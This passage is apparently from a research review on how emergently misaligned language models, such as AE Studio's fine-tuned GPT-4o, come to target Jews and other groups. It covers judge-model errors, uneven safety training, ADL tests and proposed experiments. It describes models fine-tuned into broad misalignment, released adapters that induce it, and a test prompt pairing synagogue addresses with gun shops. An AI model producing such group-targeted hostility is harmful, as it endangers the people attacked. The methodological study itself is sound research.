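The way researchers count refusals can also create or hide a difference between groups. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about each of two groups and gets 12 hostile answers for each. The model refuses 40 of the questions about the first group and none about the second. If refusals count as answers, the rate is 12% for both groups. If they don't, the rates are 20% and 12%. AE Studio's model sometimes refused to engage, and the published percentages could have been calculated either way.

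### What counts as hostile, and who decides

Some hostility is hard to recognise without historical knowledge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a report of an antisemitic incident. The model failed to identify the incident as antisemitic until they supplied definitions of specific types of harm. Definitions helped most with incidents involving rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes. A judge model without such definitions might therefore undercount hostility to Jews.

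People also disagree about what antisemitism includes. Halevy and colleagues left out incidents labelled only as anti-Israel and kept types that two leading definitions both treat as antisemitic. A test that counts hostility to Israel as hostility to Jews will probably give a higher rate for Jews than a test that doesn't.

In one answer, AE Studio's model described mobs burning Jewish businesses. A judge who counts any violent scene as hostile would count this answer, but a judge who requires the model to approve of the violence might not. If models describe persecution more often when writing about Jews than about other groups, the broader definition would widen the measured gap between Jews and those groups.

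Even when the sentences are identical, judges can score them differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted the names of 125 groups into the same hateful sentences, giving 7,668 sentences per group. They added positive and neutral sentences, bringing the total to more than 1.3 million. Seven systems then scored the sentences for hatefulness: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, Google's Perspective API, and the moderation services that OpenAI and Mistral offer. The table shows average scores for the hateful sentences on a scale from 0 to 1.

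| Type of group | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | gay people | 0.822 |
| Race | Black people, Asian people | 0.786 |
| Gender | women, transgender people | 0.769 |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims, Christians | 0.737 |
| Disability | blind people, deaf people | 0.719 |
| Immigration status | immigrants, refugees | 0.686 |
| Class | rich people, poor people | 0.576 |

Scores for the same sentences also varied between systems. Average scores ranged from 0.588 to 0.970 for sentences about Christians, from 0.627 to 0.999 for sentences about Asian people, and from 0.810 to 1.0 for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur. Fasching and Lelkes also tested hateful sentences about Jews, but they discuss antisemitism separately only in the case of friendly sentences that contain a slur. Those sentences averaged 0.526 with antisemitic slurs and 0.616 with the most severe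 anti-Black slur.

The small difference between race and religion would make hostility to Black people slightly easier to detect than hostility to Jews. The low score for class is a bigger problem for testing the stereotype content model. Tests of its predictions about envy and contempt rely partly on rich and homeless people, and some judges may not recognise attacks on these groups as hate.

These averages are only a rough guide, because each category mixes neutral names with slurs, and because a hatefulness score is not a detection rate. The study didn't establish which system was right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements.

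More recent models showed mostly small differences in a test from September 2026. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four Chinese models classify identical HateCheck sentences about seven groups. Hy4 Preview missed hostility to women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hostility to other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Most of the other differences were indistinguishable from zero. Hy4 often explained that a sentence about a woman expressed personal dislike, although it recognised the same words about a transgender person as an attack on a group.

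Wang and Song added a clearer definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not shrink significantly. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4 became worse at recognising hostility to them, with its excess miss rate rising from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

### How judge errors change a ratio

Whether errors like these could produce a fivefold gap depends on their size. Let h be the true share of hostile answers about a group, c the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate, m, is then

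m = c × h + f × (1 − h)

The first part counts hostile answers that the judge catches, and the second counts answers that it wrongly labels as hostile. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the model is equally hostile to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of hostile answers | 5% | 5% |
| Hostile answers the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.2% |
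| Measured rate | 5.5% | 3.2% |

For group A, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0545. For group B, it is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0319. The measured rate for group A is 1.7 times the rate for group B because of the judge's errors alone, since the true rate is 0.05 for both groups.

A ratio of five would require much larger errors. If the figures for group A stayed the same, the judge would have to catch only 18% of hostile answers about group B, instead of 60%. If the figures for group B stayed the same, it would have to wrongly flag about 12% of harmless answers about group A. The largest difference Wang and Song found is far smaller. A judge that caught 90% of hostile answers about one group and 81.7% about another, with no false alarms, would produce a ratio of only 1.1.

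False alarms matter most when hostility is rare. If the model gave no hostile answers about either group, the judge in the example would still report 1% for group A and 0.2% for group B, a fivefold difference. False alarms can't explain AE Studio's result as easily, because its figures seem to imply a hostility rate above 10% for Jews. The researchers also found only positive answers from the unmodified GPT-4o. A judge that often raised false alarms about Jews would probably have flagged some of those too, although the fine-tuned model's stranger answers may have been harder to classify.

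False alarm rates can be high. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's judgements with human labels. The model caught 91.9% of hateful texts, but the paper's other accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Such errors could create the fivefold gap only if most of them involved answers about Jews.

Judge errors can also hide a real difference. If the true rate for group B were 9%, the judge in the example would report 5.6%, almost the same as for group A.

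Researchers can correct these errors if they know how often the judge makes them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which rearranges the formula to find the true rate:

h = (m − f) / (c − f)

For group A, this gives (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.05, or 5%, and the same calculation gives 5% for group B. To estimate c and f separately for each group, people have to label a sample of that group's answers that the judge has also scored. An average over all groups would hide how the judge's errors differ between them.

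The sample may have to be large. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a less accurate judge, where it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the margin to a range of ten percentage points. That range is far too wide to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 3%.

### Uneven safety training

Even a perfect judge might measure differences in safety training instead of differences in what the model learned from its pretraining text.

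Kumar and colleagues found that models tended to show more stereotyping on types of bias with fewer published benchmarks. The table shows five of the nine types they tested.

| Type of bias | Published benchmarks | Stereotype score | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8 | 0.654 | 13.5% |
| Race | 7 | 0.606 | 18.1% |
| Religion | 4 | 0.581 | 17.7% |
| Class | 2 | 0.758 | 12.3% |
| Caste | 1 | 0.727 | 17.4% |

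The researchers suggest that developers concentrate on the biases that benchmarks measure, but acknowledge that they can't show this. Across all nine types of bias, the correlation between benchmarks and stereotyping is about −0.54, which is too weak to be convincing with so few types. They also write that prompts about religion drew the most refusals, but their own figures put race slightly higher.

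Kumar and colleagues asked models to match a negative description to a group. The models refused 13.6% of prompts about race and 9.6% of those about religion. This lends some support to the idea that safety training protects Black people better than Jews. But the religion prompts also covered Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, so the difference may not apply to Jews in particular.

The best evidence about Jews comes from Khorramrouz and Levy, who adapted 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset and changed only the group in each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about any other religious group, and refused those about Christians, atheists and Taoists least often. After AE Studio fine-tuned GPT-4o, it attacked Jews most, although they were among the groups it had originally protected best.

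*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also reports that models often protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. According to the paper, raw refusal rates can mislead because benchmarks include more toxic prompts about some groups than others. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided this problem by using the same requests for every group.

If fine-tuning weakens the protection from safety training, the effect on the ranking depends on how much protection remains for each group. Suppose that, without safety training, a model would give hostile answers 20% of the time when asked about group A and 20% of the time when asked about group B. Safety training blocks 99% of the hostile answers about group A and 95% of those about group B.

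| After fine-tuning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Protection unchanged | 0.2% | 1% |
| Half the protection gone for both | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| All protection gone for both | 20% | 20% |
| All gone for A, but 80% of hostile answers about B still blocked | 20% | 4% |

In the first two cases, the better-protected group still has the lower rate. In the third, safety training no longer affects the ranking, so any gap would have another cause. Group A ends up with the higher rate only in the last case, where its rate is five times group B's because its protection was strong but easier to remove.

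Uneven safety training could explain AE Studio's result if GPT-4o's protection for Jews was unusually fragile. It might be fragile if it depends on superficial cues, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that naming a group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. But neither that study nor the one by Khorramrouz and Levy tested refusals before and after fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence that protection for Jews wears off faster than protection for other groups.

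Refusals may also be a poor measure of the protection that failed. Evans noted that the insecure-code model still refuses most harmful requests, and AE Studio asked neutral questions. A model could learn to refuse requests for antisemitic text without learning to avoid antisemitism when a question seems harmless.

### The Anti-Defamation League's tests

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, has tested how well ordinary models deal with antisemitic ideas. These tests can show that a model handles such ideas badly, but testing only one group can't establish that a model targets it more than others. Only one of the three tests below directly compared Jews with another supposed culprit.

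| Test | Design | Scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating Hate* (2025) | 4 models, 86 statements, 34,400 responses | Llama worst, Gemini least biased | non-Jewish conspiracy theories |
| *The Safety Divide* | 17 open models, 10 prompts, 1,700 responses | from 57 to 84 out of 100 | no other ethnic or religious group |
| AI Index (2026) | 6 models, more than 25,000 chats | from 21 to 80 out of 100 | anti-Zionist and extremist content |

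Israel Hayom's *ADL report uncovers bias in AI models* (March 2025) covered the earliest of these studies, the ADL's *Generating Hate*. Researchers asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama how far they agreed with statements about Jews, Israel, the Holocaust and conspiracy theories, and scored each answer from 1 to 4, with 4 the least biased. On Holocaust conspiracy theories, most models averaged 3.8 or 3.9, while Llama averaged 3.3. These averages left out refusals, although Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time and Gemini only 1%. Llama's scores therefore describe a more selective set of answers than Gemini's.

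All the models except GPT showed more bias on conspiracy theories about Jews and Israel than on other conspiracy theories. One pair of statements differed only in the culprit. Every model rejected the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, but all except GPT showed significant bias when the claim blamed "the Jews" instead.

This result supports the conspiracy explanation, because the models seemed more likely to accept the same story when its culprits were Jews rather than the US government. But the US government is not an ethnic or religious group, so the comparison doesn't show whether models would treat Jews differently from Muslims or Chinese people. The researchers also asked for "the most likely answer", so a model could have predicted what other people would say instead of judging whether the claim was true.

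The AI Index covered a wider range of tasks, including survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images, according to the ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, which is further evidence that format matters. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* lists the overall scores: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Models earned more points if they refused an antisemitic request and explained why.

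On average, the models rebutted traditional anti-Jewish tropes better than anti-Zionist or extremist ideas. This fits the evidence that safety training gives Jews relatively strong protection against familiar forms of hostility. But the index compares types of content, so it doesn't show whether models protect Jews better or worse than they protect Black people.

The ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 openly available models with prompts about antisemitism, weapons and explosives. It combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a "guardrail score", which ranged from 57 for Gemma-3 to 84 for Phi-4. GPT-4o, tested for comparison, scored 94 and produced no harmful content. AE Studio's model started from GPT-4o, and therefore from a system that resisted such requests well.

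The scoring relied partly on keywords such as "racist" and "discriminate", which can also appear in answers that condemn prejudice. The researchers reviewed answers by hand to reduce such errors but accept that some may remain.

One prompt asked for the addresses of all the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, and 44% of the answers were harmful. The researchers didn't ask the same question about mosques or Black churches, so the models may have given harmful answers just as often for other groups.

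## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Testing hostility toward Jews alone would do little to separate the explanations, because almost every one predicts that misaligned models will target Jews often. A better experiment would include groups for which the explanations predict different results. The table gives rough predictions for seven groups, treating each explanation as if it were complete. The predictions assume that a researcher asks a misaligned model who is to blame for a crisis and lets the model pick its own targets.

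| Group | Envy | Contempt | Text frequency | Conspiracy role | Test artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | high | low | high | high | high |
| Asian Americans | high | low | middle | low | high |
| Rich people | high | low | middle | high | low |
| Freemasons | low | low | low | high | low |
| Roma | low | high | low | middle | high |
| Homeless people | low | high | low | low | low |
| Black people | low | middle | high | low | high |

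The table's entries for envy and contempt mostly follow the American surveys by Fiske and colleagues. The envy entries also draw on Glick's account of scapegoating, and the contempt entries on the BIAS map. The surveys didn't cover Roma, but Russians rated them low on both warmth and competence in *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia*. The surveys didn't cover Freemasons either, and the envy entry for Freemasons is based on the assumption that few people envy them today.

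The other columns involve more guesswork. Nobody seems to have published counts of hostile mentions for all seven groups. The frequency explanation might predict high rates for Freemasons and Roma if the researcher named each group instead of letting the model choose, because people write little about them and much of it may be hostile. The last column assumes that judge models recognise attacks on ethnic and religious groups more readily than attacks on rich or homeless people, as Fasching and Lelkes found for social class. It also assumes that they overlook attacks on Freemasons.

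Only the conspiracy explanation predicts more hostility toward Freemasons than toward Asian Americans. If Asian Americans receive more hostility, then envy, text frequency and test design all remain possible explanations. Comparing hostility toward rich people and Black people would help narrow these down because, of the three, only envy predicts more hostility toward rich people.

### Ready-made misaligned models

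Researchers outside the big AI companies can now get a misaligned model without training one themselves. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues released adapters that make open models broadly misaligned. An adapter is a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that changes a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights unchanged. The team trained these adapters on bad medical advice, reckless sports advice or risky financial advice. Anyone with a suitable computer can attach one to a model and ask it questions.

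Researchers can also train their own adapters, for instance on insecure code like AE Studio's. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training one takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor. That is fast enough that a researcher could train several copies on each kind of bad data and check whether they all attack the same groups.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) attached the released adapters to three models and gave them an unfinished message from a user. The user says that a coin toss will decide whether to ask for a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. A neutral text predictor should give heads and tails the same probability. Nguyen scored each model by the probability of the result that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the result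 that leads to the harmful one, averaged over 400 versions of the message.

Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.62 without an adapter and about 0.11 with either the sports or the financial adapter. Llama 3.1 8B slightly favored the harmless result without an adapter, but favored the harmful one with the sports and financial adapters (−0.14 and −0.17) and showed almost no preference with the medical adapter. Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest of the three models, changed least.

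The user requests in these adapters' training data were all ordinary, and the adapters were trained only on the assistant's answers. They still changed the models' predictions of what a user would say next. Misalignment might therefore affect what a model predicts about social groups outside the assistant's turns, but Nguyen's tasks did not compare groups.

Any test with adapters needs a control, because harmless fine-tuning can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. A dataset of scatological preferences gave 4.5%. The medical data can supply the control, since it contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) added safe answers to the financial data too, for a total of 6,000 pairs. If the model trained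 on good advice attacks the same groups at the same rates, bad advice can't be the reason those groups are targeted.

Results from adapters may not apply to every kind of fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), an adapter trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, did not, even with the same data.

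As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published any of the following five experiments on a misaligned model, though researchers have run parts of some of them on ordinary models.

### Comparing many groups at once

The most direct test would measure targeting rates for many groups and check which group characteristics predict them. The 98 groups that Wu and colleagues scored for warmth and competence are a good starting point. For each group, the researcher would also need a count of hostile mentions and a rating of how often conspiracy stories cast it as the plotter. OLMo 3 would suit this design because its developers publish saved copies from several stages of its training, along with the training text, in which the researcher could count the hostile mentions.

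The researcher would then fit an equation such as this one:

ln(t / (1 − t)) = b₀ + b₁ × coldness + b₂ × competence + b₃ × coldness × competence + b₄ × ln(hostile mentions) + b₅ × plotter rating

Here t is a group's targeting rate, and the left side converts it to a scale without upper or lower limits. The numbers b₁ to b₅ measure how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same.

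If envy drives the hostility, competence should make cold groups more frequent targets, so b₃ should be positive. If contempt drives it, competence should make them less frequent targets, so b₃ should be negative. The frequency explanation predicts that only b₄ will matter, and the conspiracy explanation predicts that b₅ will matter most. If the gaps between groups come from the test, switching to another judge model should change the results.

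This design's main weakness is that each group contributes only one point to the comparison. Asking more questions makes each group's rate more precise but doesn't add points. KNOMAD's *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017), a presentation on the stereotype content model, also treats the group as the unit of analysis and describes surveys of 16 to 30 groups. With 25 groups, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.40 in either direction, even if the researcher knows every targeting rate exactly. The margin is about 0.20 with 98 groups and about 0.75 with the seven groups in the table of predictions, so a regression on those seven alone would be useless.

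The predictors are also often correlated, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. If two predictors correlate at r, n groups provide about as much information about each predictor as n × (1 − r²) groups with uncorrelated scores would. In the Russian study, the correlation between warmth and competence ranged from −0.19 to 0.92 across samples. At 0.92, the 98 groups would provide only as much information as about 15 groups with uncorrelated scores. Adding the causes of stereotypes, such as status and competition, as predictors would make this problem worse. Across the 41 groups in *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, status correlated with competence at 0.81, and competition correlated with warmth at −0.77.

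Hostile mentions and conspiracy roles also overlap because conspiracy stories are hostile text. If the equation includes both, b₄ may reflect hostility that conspiracy stories caused. Counting conspiratorial passages separately from other hostile passages would reduce this problem, though many texts contain both.

### Inventing groups

Researchers who invent groups can choose which characteristics go together, and the groups have no history in the training text. Psychologists have used this method on people. In *Social Structure Shapes Cultural Stereotypes and Emotions*, Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske (2009) gave 120 participants a scenario about an immigrant group that had high or low status and either did or did not compete with others. Participants then rated how people would probably stereotype the group and what emotions they would feel toward it.

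A researcher could write eight descriptions of a fictional people, one for each combination of warm or cold, capable or incapable, and plotting or not plotting. A misaligned model would read one description, then answer questions about that people's future and about who caused a recent disaster. The researcher would change the people's made-up name from run to run to prevent its sound from affecting the result.

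The envy explanation predicts that the model will be most hostile to a people described as cold and able, even if they don't plot, while the contempt explanation predicts most hostility to those described as cold and unable. If conspiracy stories matter most, plotting should increase hostility regardless of the rest of the description. The frequency explanation predicts no difference, since the model's training data contains no attacks on any of these names. A judge's bias toward particular group names couldn't produce a difference either.

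The frequency prediction could fail if the model treats an invented group as a stand-in for a real one. A minority described as clever, cold and secretive resembles an antisemitic stereotype, so the model might draw on what it has learned about Jews. The researcher could check by asking the model which real group the description resembles and by looking for specifically antisemitic accusations, such as ritual murder, that the description didn't mention.

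Describing a group as plotting also makes it sound cold, so it is hard to write a convincing group that is both warm and plotting. One solution is to describe a people who secretly coordinate to fund hospitals. If the model attacks them as much as it attacks secret schemers, secrecy and coordination are enough to provoke hostility. If it doesn't, secrecy and coordination matter only when combined with bad intentions.

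Negative descriptions could also make any model's answers more negative, so the unmodified model and a model trained on good advice should answer the same questions. Only the misaligned model's extra hostility should count.

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) comes closest to this design. It simulated groups of AI agents and varied the realistic threats (to safety or resources) and symbolic threats (to values) between them. Symbolic threats had less effect when a realistic threat was also present. Agents in the majority group committed more hostile acts, particularly when the groups lived apart. The descriptions of a fictional people should therefore keep its size and its contact with other groups the same. The simulation did not vary competence or plotting, so it can't separate the explanations.

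### Making a group seem colder or more able

Steering would test whether a model's own representations of warmth and competence affect whom it attacks. Wu and colleagues located these representations in Llama 3.3 70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it toward honesty, using a direction found in the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Directions from an ordinary model can therefore still work after fine-tuning makes the model misaligned, at least for honesty.

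A researcher could combine the two studies by steering the misaligned Llama while it processes a group's name, for example to make homeless people seem more competent. The envy explanation predicts that the model would then blame them more often when asked who caused a crisis, because they would seem able to have caused it. The contempt explanation predicts that it would blame them less often. If hostility depends on how often people attack a name in the training text, or on which names usually appear there as plotters, changing a group's competence should make little difference. A test artefact could produce a difference only if steering also changed the wording in a way that affected the judge.

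Steering toward coldness is harder to interpret because it could make the model's own voice colder and so increase hostility to everyone. A rise in attacks on the steered group alone would be more convincing than a general rise. The researcher should also steer by the same amount in a random direction as a check.

The same amount of steering may also affect some groups more than others. When Wu and colleagues steered the model toward warmth while it wrote reviews of professors, its score for warm language rose by 37 points for Hispanic men but only 13 for Black men. The researcher would therefore have to measure how much steering changed the model's warmth toward each group. Wu and colleagues also measured steering on a large scale for warmth only, so someone would first have to show that the competence direction works reliably.

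### Asking in other languages

If envy drives the hostility, a misaligned model's main targets should change when it answers in the language of a society that envies different people. Participants in the Russian study saw Americans, Germans, Japanese and Chinese people as competent but cold, so the model should attack these groups more often in Russian than in English. Results for Japanese people would be especially informative, because Russian conspiracy stories probably mention them much less than they mention Americans. The conspiracy explanation therefore predicts more attacks in Russian on Americans but not on Japanese people.

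The contempt explanation predicts more attacks on Roma and Chechens, whom the Russian participants rated low on both dimensions. The frequency explanation predicts that the targets will match the groups most often attacked in Russian text, so the researcher would need to count hostile mentions in Russian. The ranking could also change if the judge model is worse at recognising hostility in Russian. Having Russian speakers judge a sample of answers would help to detect this.

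Le Jeune and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment, in a study of ordinary models in ten languages. They chose majority and minority identities for each language, such as Christians and Muslims for French. Where the results were significant, models generally produced more harmful stereotypes about a minority in the language of the society where it is a minority, and fewer about the majority.

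Christians were an exception. Models produced more harmful stereotypes about them in the seven languages of mainly Christian societies than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, perhaps because the word "Christians" is associated with different people in different languages. Spanish was another exception, with fewer harmful stereotypes about Muslims than the researchers expected.

These results suggest that no single ranking of targets will hold in every language, but they don't favour the envy explanation. Text in any language probably contains more hostility toward local minorities, whether people envy or despise them, so the frequency explanation predicts the same pattern.

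Changing the language may also leave the position of Jews unchanged. In nine of the ten languages, models gave Jewish characters jobs in business, finance or law disproportionately often. A model that targets Jews in all of these languages could be reproducing envy or conspiracy stories that exist in all of them. Ethnic Chinese minorities in Southeast Asia, whom people often stereotype as wealthy traders, may provide the clearest contrast, but Le Jeune and colleagues covered no Southeast Asian language.

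This design also needs a model that is equally misaligned in each language. If an adapter trained on English advice has less effect in Russian, every targeting rate could fall, and small differences between groups would be harder to detect. Training a separate adapter on translated advice would help.

### Changing the judge, the names and the wording

Researchers can test for judge bias using saved answers, without querying the model again. They take an answer that attacks one group, replace the group's name with another, and have several judge models score both versions. Any difference in a judge's scores comes from the judge, because the rest of the text is the same. Some answers stop making sense after the swap, such as an attack on synagogues changed to target Buddhists. The test therefore works best on general insults and threats, and it can't show whether a judge misses accusations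 that apply to only one group.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Le Jeune and colleagues had people and models classify associations as harmful or harmless, the models' labels matched the human panel's in 77% of cases on average. The figure was 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 61% for GPT-5 Nano.

A judge's instructions can also affect which groups appear to be targeted. The scoring guide in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) illustrates harmful answers with statements about Black people and feminism. A judge with this guide might detect hostility to those groups more easily than hostility to Jews or Roma. Rescoring the same answers with different examples in the guide would test this.

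Testing the effects of group names and question topics requires new answers from the model. The researcher could ask about both "Jews" and "Jewish people", or both "the rich" and "wealthy people", and could mix questions about crises with questions about housing or medical care. Crisis questions should widen the gap between Jews and Black people if Glick is right, while questions about care should bring out contempt.

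If the ranking of groups stays the same after all these changes, it is much less likely to be an artefact of the test. But the results would help choose between envy, text frequency and conspiracy stories as explanations only where the type of question changes the ranking. Several judges could share the same bias, so human readers should still check a sample of answers for every group.

Researchers could avoid judge models by adapting Nguyen's coin toss. An unfinished message could say that a coin toss will decide which of two families, one Jewish and one Black, has to leave its home. The researcher would then compare the model's probabilities for heads and tails. Nguyen used four versions of each pair of tasks, changing the order and the side of the coin, so that a general preference for "heads" or for the first option would cancel out, and the same could be done for pairs of groups. This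 test would measure bias against a group rather than open hostility, so it could supplement the targeting rate but not replace it.

### How many answers the tests need

Comparing two groups takes more answers than most studies of emergent misalignment collect. Suppose the true targeting rates are p₁ and p₂. A researcher who uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) needs about this many answers per group:

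n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 5% and 2.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.025², or about 900. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this type of calculation.

The formula is valid only if answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If each question has m answers, with a correlation of ρ between them, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers. With 30 answers per question and a correlation of 0.1, that is 3.9 times as many, or about 3,500 per group. The table shows how this affects several comparisons.

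| True rates | Independent answers per group | With 30 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | 60 | 240 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 1,700 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 3,500 |
| 7% and 5% | 2,200 | 8,600 |

A fivefold gap like AE Studio's is therefore easy to detect, but the gap between 7% for Muslims and just under 5% for Black people is not. If AE Studio divided its 10,000 questions evenly among nine groups, each group received about 1,100, half the number needed to detect the smaller gap even if all the answers were independent.

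Adding questions helps much more than repeating them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction that counts perfectly correlated answers to one question as a single answer, and uncorrelated ones separately. Many researchers ask the same eight questions repeatedly. Tennant, Timm and colleagues asked each one 30 times in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked each one 50 times. The table shows how many independent answers these samples are equivalent to if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1.

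| Study | Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | 8 | 30 | 240 | 62 |
| *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* | 8 | 50 | 400 | 68 |
| *Position* | 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 75 |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | 240 | 4 | 960 | 738 |

Eight questions can never provide the equivalent of more than 80 independent answers, however often the researcher repeats them. These studies measured misalignment in general, which is often common enough to detect with a small sample, but a study of social groups would need more than eight questions. Using the same questions for every group would reduce the number of answers needed, because a question that provokes unusual hostility would raise hostility toward all the groups.

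Comparing seven groups with each other means testing 21 pairs, and about one pair will look significant by chance even if the model treats all the groups alike. Chandrahas examined a published ranking of nine language models that had each answered 14,042 test questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

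Comparing every pair among seven groups takes 21 tests, so the strictest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 21. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2.5% rate would then take about 1,700 independent answers per group instead of 900. A researcher who commits in advance to only two comparisons, Asian Americans with Freemasons and rich people with Black people, would need about 1,100 per group.
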